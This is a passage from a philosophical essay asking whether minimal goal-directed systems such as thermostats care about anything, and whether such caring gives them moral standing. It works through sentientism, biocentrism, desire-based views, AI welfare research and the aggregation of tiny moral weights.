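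The capacity to feel also seems to be able to disappear while complexity stays roughly the same. A patient under deep general anaesthesia has the same neurons as an hour earlier, with almost the same connections, but as far as anyone can tell nothing feels good or bad to her. And people born without a cerebellum, which normally contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, still have feelings and attachments.

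A defender of complexity might answer that the brain's activity, unlike its structure, does become simpler under anaesthesia. Kagan and colleagues mention one measure of this, the *perturbational complexity index*, which depends on how far the record of a brain's response to a stimulus can be compressed. Researchers have proposed that a higher score is a sign of consciousness in patients who can't respond. The test may be useful for human patients, but Kagan and colleagues observe that a device can make a signal harder to compress merely by responding to it with random noise, so even here complexity seems to be a sign of something else.

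Their own proposal, which makes changing rules a necessary condition of agency, separates what a system does with information from how many parts it has. If we leave out random noise, a system that receives the input $I$ and produces the output $R$ belongs to one of three classes:

$$\text{I: } R_t = \alpha_t I_t \qquad \text{II: } R_t = \mathcal{T}[I_t] \qquad \text{III: } R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t], \;\; \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

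A Class I system only scales its input up or down, by an amount $\alpha_t$ that doesn't depend on the input. A Class II system transforms the input by a rule $\mathcal{T}$ that may involve memory but never changes. In a Class III system, the output also changes the rule for next time. A Rube Goldberg machine remains in Class I however many steps it has. But Kagan and colleagues reached Class III in a simulation of a single *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on what has passed through it before. They only had to add a slow adjustment of its sensitivity and offset. When they plotted output against a repeating input, the plain memristor traced the same loop each time, while the adjusted memristor's loop gradually drifted.

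This measure is clearer than complexity, but it seems to admit even an ordinary thermostat. A thermostat's contacts wear a little each time they close, and after some years it may switch at a slightly different temperature. Its past outputs have then changed its rule, which seems to satisfy the equation for Class III. Kagan and colleagues could reply that wear isn't adaptive, but the equation doesn't require the change to be adaptive. The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on what we call a rule. If we treat $\mathcal{T}_t$ as part of the system's memory, one unchanging rule governs the whole system, and a Class III system becomes a Class II system. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who object to making agency depend on an observer's perspective. They claim only that Class III is necessary for agency, but the learning thermostat that struck matches under its own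 sensor would meet that condition too.

### Intelligence without caring

A traditional chess program is Popperian in Dennett's terms, because it examines thousands of possible moves and rejects the bad ones without playing them. If its programmers wrote all its rules for judging positions and it never learns from its games, it isn't Skinnerian or even Humean. Engineers can therefore build an upper floor of Dennett's tower without the floors below it, even if evolution always built them in order. The missing floors include the part of the tower that had most to do with valuing, a test of success that works through the creature's own life.

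An animal can also care strongly about something it barely understands. Dennett reports that in an experiment, Lars Wilsson played beavers recordings of running water, and they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Apparently the sound is enough to make a beaver start building, and it doesn't need to know what a dam is for. Dennett says that beavers hate the sound. If he is right, a beaver minds it much more than a chess program minds losing its queen, although the program is far better at planning ahead.

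*Does anything matter to an LLM?* challenges this separation as it applies to language models. If meaning requires that things matter, then a language model's internal states can play a cognitive role only if the model is an agent with interests of its own. A model that knew a lot and cared about nothing would be impossible, and we would have to choose between crediting it with interests and denying that it knows anything. But the chess program makes this choice look unnecessary. When it rates a lost position as winning, it is wrong by the rules of chess, and it doesn't need to mind losing in order to be wrong. (Someone who holds that borrowed standards never give real meaning will say that the program only counts as wrong for us.)

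Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything like preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more closely. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural preferences models expressed were highly unstable when the format of the questions changed. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies. A stable ranking would be evidence of preference in the economists' sense, but it wouldn't show that a model evaluates the outcomes, just as the worms' consistent choices didn't show that they evaluated their food. Models have also learned from a great deal of text in which people rank things. If the ranking is unstable, that is evidence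 against settled preferences but doesn't rule them out, since people's answers to surveys also change with the wording.

Dung gives text-only language models low scores for autonomy and efficacy because they wait for a prompt and need a person to act on what they write. Connecting such a model to a web browser and a bank account, and leaving it to work for hours, would raise both scores. But nothing inside the model would change, so it is hard to see how this could make it start to care. The idea that complex desires must be built from simpler ones supports the same conclusion, since adding tools doesn't supply any simpler desires.

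### Does a gradual series rule out a real difference?

Doctor and colleagues recommend asking what kind of mind a system has and how much of it. They think it is futile to ask whether a system is cognitive, because biology offers no sharp boundary between cognitive and non-cognitive systems. Ion channels, neurotransmitter machinery and the other main components of neurons existed in single-celled organisms long before brains evolved. Bioengineers can also combine any supposedly non-cognitive system with a cognitive one.

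The history of neurons is good evidence against a sudden leap, but the parts of something can be much older than the thing itself. Feathers appeared before flight, and many feathered dinosaurs couldn't fly. It would be odd to say that they flew a little because they had feathers. The argument from hybrids is weaker. Surgeons implant pacemakers in people, and the pacemaker doesn't acquire a small share of the patient's mind.

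A gradual series can also begin with a long stretch of nothing. Let $x$ be how far along some series a system is, and let $c(x)$ be how much it cares. Two possibilities are

$$c(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(x) = \max(0,\; x - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is a point partway along. The second curve stays at zero until $\theta$ and then rises smoothly. It has no jump anywhere, so finding no jump in evolution doesn't favour the first curve over the second. Somebody who accepts the second can agree that animals just past $\theta$ care only very slightly, and that we may never be able to say exactly where $\theta$ is, and still hold that a thermostat doesn't care at all.

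Gradual causes can also have fairly sudden effects, as when ice warms steadily and then melts. Rolston expects such thresholds in the history of caring, and unlimited associative learning could be one of them. However, nobody has shown that feeling appeared this way.

What we measure matters more than whether the scale is a smooth curve or a step. If we measure the reach of a system's goals, a thermostat scores slightly above zero, and humans have much more of the same thing. But a thermostat is usually assumed to have no felt valence at all, so the pain of a toothache can't be a larger amount of something the thermostat has.

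## Does minimal caring matter morally

For two hours of the night with the open window, the bedroom was colder than 19.5 °C. The thermostat cared about the temperature in the minimal sense, and it wasn't getting its result. Shutting the window was good for the sleeper and for whoever pays the bill. Whether anyone also had even a slight reason to shut it for the thermostat's sake depends on what gives a thing moral standing. Philosophers' theories of moral standing give answers ranging from no reason at all to a very slight one.

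### No feeling, no interests

According to *sentientism*, only beings that can feel good or bad have moral standing. Peter Singer defended this view in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He called the capacity for suffering and enjoyment "a prerequisite for having interests at all", in a passage Chalmers quotes in *Sentience and Moral Status*. Singer's example was a schoolboy kicking a stone along a road. This isn't against the stone's interests, because nothing the boy does can affect its welfare. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked, because being kicked would make it suffer.

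Singer argues that we can owe something to a being for its own sake only if it has interests, and that it can have interests only if it can feel. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg reached a similar conclusion in 1974. He thought that interests consist of wants and aims, and that a being with no awareness has no wants or aims of the relevant kind. A car needs oil, he observed, but running out of it is no tragedy for the car. Feinberg called objects without wants or aims "mere things". According to *Consider the Xenobot*, almost all environmental ethicists still put artifacts in that class.

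On the view that we can have obligations only to things that feel, we can't owe it to a thermostat to shut a window if the thermostat feels nothing. Likewise, if a bacterium feels nothing, we can't owe it protection from a toxin, even though the toxin is bad for it in the thin biological sense.

The sentientist argument is weak where it claims that interests require feeling, because "interest" has two meanings. A man who never thinks about his lungs takes no interest in them, but clean air is still in his interest. Sentientists can explain this case, since damaged lungs will sooner or later cause him distress or cut short his pleasures. To test their claim properly, we need something that never feels anything but can still do well or badly.

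### Can things go badly for a maple?

*Biocentrism* is the view that every living thing, including a tree, has moral standing because it has a good of its own. Moosavi describes several arguments for this view in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Kenneth Goodpaster (1978) pointed to plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves". Paul Taylor (1986) described each organism as pursuing its own good in its own way. Gary Varner (1998) based the goals of organisms on natural selection.

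They all rely on the idea that organisms have parts with functions. A maple's roots have the function of taking up water, so watering the tree is good for it. Acid rain is bad for the tree because it stops the leaves from performing their function. None of this requires the tree to have a mind, or anybody else to know that the tree exists.

But a thermostat's parts have functions too. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, set out an argument that applies to both:

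1. The thing's parts are there because of what such parts do. Natural selection preserved roots because they take up water, and a designer chose the metal strip because it bends as the room cools.
2. Anything whose parts are there for this kind of reason is organised toward goals.
3. Anything organised toward goals has a good of its own.

It follows that a thermostat has a good of its own, and presumably that some things are bad for it, such as a lit match under its sensor. Basl and Sandler accept this result, which other philosophers have treated as proof that the biocentrists made a mistake. They were interested in synthetic organisms, such as bacteria that engineers design and build. Because these are both alive and artificial, it is harder to draw a line between organisms and artifacts. Basl and Sandler consider several ways to draw one and reject them all.

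| Proposed difference | Basl and Sandler's reply |
|---|---|
| Organisms are alive | This names a difference without explaining why it matters. |
| Organisms respond to change and repair themselves | Many computers do too. They speed up their fans when they get hot, and they remove viruses. |
| Organisms come from natural selection | Withdrawing nutrients is bad for an engineered bacterium too. |
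| An artifact's goals come from its designer's intentions | If parents could predispose a child to want to be a musician, the goal would still be the child's own. |
| People make artifacts for their own use | People bred dogs to herd sheep, but a broken leg is still bad for the dog. |

The child and the dog are weak examples because both can feel, and a sentientist will say this is why they have interests. The engineered bacterium is a better example, but unlike a thermostat, it also rebuilds itself. Anyone who thinks self-maintenance gives a system its own stake has a reason to treat the bacterium and the thermostat differently, beyond calling the bacterium alive.

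Moosavi questions the second and third premises. She borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau in which a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, but nobody would say that creating the backwash is its goal or that being pinned does it any good. So an effect can explain why something is still there without benefiting anyone.

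She also points out that a thing can have a goal without benefiting when it is reached. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits, not the eyes. Similarly, the thermostat is for keeping the room warm, but the sleeper benefits. So one can grant that the thermostat is organised toward a goal and still deny that it has a good of its own. This is the best reply to the artifact argument, but it requires biocentrists to show that the maple itself benefits. Moosavi thinks they can do this only if they stop trying to reduce biological functions to facts about causes and history.

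Basl and Sandler's premises also imply that a flower that came together by pure chance would have no goals, like the torpedo assembled by accident in a scrapyard. Acid would therefore do it no harm, though the same acid would harm an identical ordinary flower. Basl and Sandler accept this odd consequence too, because they know of no better basis for saying that things can go well or badly for a plant.

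Basl later concluded that interests of this kind exist but don't count morally. He imagined the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artifacts, and judged that she had no duty to spare them. If a maple's interests are of the same kind, they don't count either, and biocentrism is false. A review of his book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* presents this as a dilemma in which biocentrists must either give up the idea that plants have a welfare or give moral standing to many things that, according to Basl, nobody will want to include. Moosavi replies that we would make the same judgement about the last woman if her artifacts had no interests, so the example doesn't show that they have interests that don't count.

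### Desires that nobody feels

Someone who thinks trees have no moral standing might still hesitate to deny it to a being that wants things. On one common theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not getting it pleases her. If that theory is right, perhaps a desire could matter morally even in a being that feels nothing.

Kammerer (2022) argues in *Ethics Without Sentience* that ethics should stop relying on feeling. He assumes materialism, the view that the mind consists entirely of physical processes, and infers that consciousness can't be quite what it seems to be when we introspect. This causes two problems for views that base ethics on feeling. First, other animals' brain processes resemble ours only in some respects, and there may be no fact about whether the resemblance is close enough for the animals to be conscious. Second,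 our confidence that pain is bad comes largely from how pain seems to us when we feel it. If that impression misleads us about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about how much pain matters.

Kammerer suggests that we could base ethics on desire. An animal's pain would then be bad because the animal wants it to stop. We can define wanting by what it does, so biologists could study it without first solving the problem of consciousness. He allows for many degrees of desire, from the simplest evaluations, which bacteria might make, to caring in Frankfurt's sense, and thinks that desires near the top of this range matter more.

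Dung defended sentientism against both objections, and Kammerer (2024) answered him in *Sentientism still under threat*. Desire seems to face the first problem too. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat has a goal, but Bennett's unity condition and Schroeder's requirement of reward learning both rule out its wanting anything. Kammerer can reply that once we pick a definition, there will be a fact about which things meet it, but picking the definition would then partly decide who counts morally, which is what he objected to in the case of consciousness. The second problem may also apply to desire, since our desires seem important to us partly because of how they feel.

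The blog post *Why only conscious preferences matter* tries to keep preferences at the centre of ethics without counting those of thermostats. It grants that thermostats have preferences or goals, but it measures a preference's strength by how strongly it attracts the attention of the one who has it. A thermostat can't pay attention to anything, so on this view its preferences have zero strength and no moral weight.

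A commenter objected that plants seem to weigh their needs against each other without paying attention, for example by tolerating drier soil where there is more light. Another asked about an AI system with so much capacity that it never needed to focus. It would be strange if our preferences counted only because our brains are too limited to attend to everything at once. The author conceded that the idea was incomplete and might be wrong. Strength does seem easier to achieve than the author assumes. A heater that runs harder the colder the room gets has something like a stronger response to a bigger disappointment, but nobody will think this gives it moral weight.

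### Killing a Vulcan to save an hour

In a thought experiment, Chalmers imagines beings that are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. (A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being.) He calls them *Vulcans*, and they are an extreme version of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously see, think and act, and they pursue projects, such as advancing science, because they judge these projects important.

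Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, who lacks the capacity to feel good or bad, to save yourself an hour's drive. He also thinks you shouldn't kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. If he is right, sentientism in the sense used here is false, because Vulcans have moral standing without that capacity.

Chalmers offers an argument for people who don't share this intuition. He imagines humans whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be surprising if removing the last trace of feeling made it acceptable to kill them for convenience. If they matter much less, it seems that real people with muted emotions matter less than excitable ones, which he finds even worse. A sentientist could accept the surprising conclusion and say that feeling, however faint, is what gives a being a welfare. This is consistent, but it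 means that a very faint feeling makes a large moral difference.

The philosopher Declan Smithies argues that beings without feelings have nothing that justifies their actions. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds, but not because he wants to hear the news or enjoy the music. Smithies doubts that Radioman has any good reason to turn radios on, or even that he really wants to. Chalmers replies that Vulcans are different because they believe that their goals are worth pursuing. This is a good reply for Vulcans, but it doesn't apply to the thermostat, which is much like Radioman. The thermostat turns on a heater whenever its sensor reaches 19.5 °C and has no belief about whether warmth is worth having.

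The Vulcan thought experiment supports part of the desire-based view by suggesting that a desire can matter even if satisfying it brings no pleasure. Berridge's separation of wanting from liking makes such desires more plausible. But Vulcans are conscious, so the thought experiment doesn't show that desires matter in a being with no experience.

Chalmers considers whether desires matter morally without consciousness by imagining *zombies*, beings as much like humans as possible except that they aren't conscious. He would save one human over five zombies, but he is unsure whether he would save one conscious chicken over a planet of zombies. He is willing to suppose that zombies have desires, but he has no strong sense that those desires give them moral standing.

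If a Vulcan's wish to advance science matters although nothing about it feels good or bad, Chalmers needs to explain why the Vulcan must have other conscious experiences, such as seeing colours or hearing sounds, for the wish to matter. His answer, which he calls speculative, is that things can mean something only to a conscious being. By contrast, Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, suggests that mental states with no felt character may account for much of a creature's moral standing. Mogensen, in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, also thinks that a being that isn't conscious could benefit from getting what it wants, but only under much more restrictive conditions than earlier arguments implied.

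Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this kind of reasoning to *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files in which it records its beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences. They argue that such programs may have wellbeing whether or not they are conscious. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think our uncertainty about it should change how we treat these systems. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* replies that the leading theories of wellbeing don't have this implication. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, objects that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments have stranger consequences than the view they reject. A desire recorded in one of these files is at least more like a desire than a thermostat's setting is, because the program can combine it with many beliefs to make many plans, though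 this doesn't make it any more likely that the program feels something when a plan fails.

Other recent work on AI welfare treats agency as a route to moral standing in its own right. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, and also that some will soon be robust agents, which pursue goals using states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions. They thought either might be enough for moral standing, but didn't claim that any existing system had it. Researchers have since looked for evidence in models' behaviour. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with what they did, and found that how well the two matched depended on the model and the conditions. In a second experiment, the models' answers were generally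 inconsistent when the experimenters varied the set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that language models behave robustly as though some things were good for them and others bad, but it doesn't conclude that they are conscious. Robust agency requires far more than minimal caring, so this work doesn't support moral standing for a thermostat.

### Can behaviour settle who counts?

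These experiments measure behaviour, and philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is enough to settle moral standing. John Danaher has argued that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that has moral standing, we should treat it as having the same standing, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, we could decide how to treat robots without first deciding whether they have minds. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that this approach doesn't work.

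Köhler's first example comes from the philosopher Ned Block. At any point in her life, a person can tell apart only finitely many inputs and respond in only finitely many ways. So in principle, someone could list what she would do in every situation she might face and put the list on a chip in a body like hers. This "Blockhead twin" would behave exactly as she does by looking up each response. If you could save only one of them from being crushed by a boulder, it seems obvious that you should save the woman. Köhler thinks the best explanation is that we think the twin has no mind.

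Danaher counts the workings of the brain as behaviour too, so he can say that the twin doesn't really behave like the woman. Köhler points out that this makes his test agree with functionalism, the theory that a system has a mind because of how its inner states interact with one another and with its inputs and outputs. He then imagines everyone on Earth playing the part of one neuron by phoning certain numbers whenever certain others call. Together they control a robot that behaves like a human being. People who think that this "Global Brain" has no mind will readily shut it down to save someone's life. If a functionalist persuades them that it has a mind like ours, they will change their judgement about its moral standing and face a real dilemma, even though its behaviour is the same as before.

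Köhler finds the same pattern in an experiment in which children aged nine to fifteen talked and played with a robot called Robovie for about 15 minutes. An adult then ordered the robot into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Anyone in the child's place would probably feel sorry for it. But a person in another room was controlling Robovie, and Köhler expects us to withdraw our moral concern once we learn this.

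Köhler relies on what his readers will find obvious and reports no survey of what people think. He also sets aside theories that would give moral standing to many more things, so he doesn't refute biocentrism, and he allows that we might owe a magnificent oak a different kind of regard. But his argument is a convincing reply to anyone who infers how we should treat a system directly from what it does. Someone who claims that a thermostat's switching gives us a duty to shut the window would have to say which state of mind the switching reveals.

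### Ten billion thermostats

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks moral concern should decrease gradually as systems get simpler. In his view, the processes that make up a human mind don't differ sharply from processes elsewhere, so our concepts for minds apply even to very simple things, though to a vanishingly small degree. He also thinks that how far we extend our concern beyond brains like our own is partly up to us. On this view, thermostats get some weight, but so little that they would matter only in enormous numbers.

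Tomasik's critics have compared consciousness to a piston steam engine. Someone who loves these engines but doesn't know how they work might well think that every machine is a piston steam engine to some extent. If she took one apart, she would find particular parts that have to fit together in a particular way, and she would stop thinking that a trombone is partly a steam engine. Tomasik answers that pointing to an engine and saying "I value that" leaves it unclear whether you value only engines of that type or machines in general. This is a fair point about values. But if we value the absence of felt pain, then whether a thermostat has any pain doesn't seem to be up to us.

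Even a tiny weight can have large consequences. Let $w$ be the weight of one device compared with one human, and let $h$ be how badly it fares, where 1 is the worst that can happen to it. If we add up the harm to $N$ devices, the total is

$$L = N \times w \times h$$

Suppose each device has a billionth of a human's weight, and something destroys ten billion of them. Then $L = 10^{10} \times 10^{-9} \times 1 = 10$. Together the devices have ten times the weight of one person, so if we had to choose between saving the devices and saving the person, we ought to save the devices.

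Hardly anyone will accept this conclusion, and one could reject several of the premises. A sentientist will say that $w$ is zero. Someone who accepts a positive weight can still ask why it should be a billionth, since the result depends entirely on that figure.

| Weight of one device | Ten billion devices equal |
|---|---|
| One millionth of a human | 10,000 people |
| One billionth | 10 people |
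| One trillionth | One hundredth of a person |

One could also question the value of $h$. A cold night is not as bad for a thermostat as being crushed, if either is bad for it at all. If an open window takes away only a thousandth of what each device has to lose, ten billion open windows add up to a hundredth of what one person has to lose, even if each device counts for a billionth of a person.

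If simple devices have moral standing, it isn't clear how to count them. An office block might have a thousand thermostats, or one computer that does the same job with a thousand feedback loops. Replacing the thermostats with the computer removes 999 beings with moral standing if we count physical devices. If we count feedback loops instead, an ordinary phone may contain a great many of these beings.

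Some philosophers think that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one person's death, and they could say the same about harms to thermostats. But most people think five deaths are worse than one, so anyone who takes this view has to explain when harms add up and when they don't.

The sum looks even stranger if satisfied goals count as well as frustrated ones. A manufacturer could then do as much good as saving several lives by producing billions of thermostats and setting each one to the temperature its room already has. To avoid this, we could say that frustrating a goal is bad but that creating a goal in order to satisfy it does no good. But then it might be kindest to stop making thermostats, since every thermostat's goal will be frustrated at some point when its room gets too cold.

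Moral uncertainty can lead to the same numbers. Chalmers says that if he really had to choose, he would kill the chicken and spare the planet of zombies, because he isn't certain that zombies don't matter. He thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance that thermostats matter as much as people gives ten billion thermostats an expected weight of ten people.

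A small chance of full moral weight is different from a certainty of tiny weight. If thermostats certainly have a billionth of our weight, letting ten billion of them be destroyed is as bad as letting ten people die. If they have a one-in-a-billion chance of full weight, letting them be destroyed almost certainly does them no harm, but there is a minute chance that it is worse than letting everyone on Earth die. Someone who refuses to let minute chances decide what to do can ignore the thermostats in the second case but not in the first. Nothing we know about thermostats supports one in a billion over one in a trillion, as either a weight or a probability, yet the choice between them decides whether we should save one person or the ten billion thermostats.
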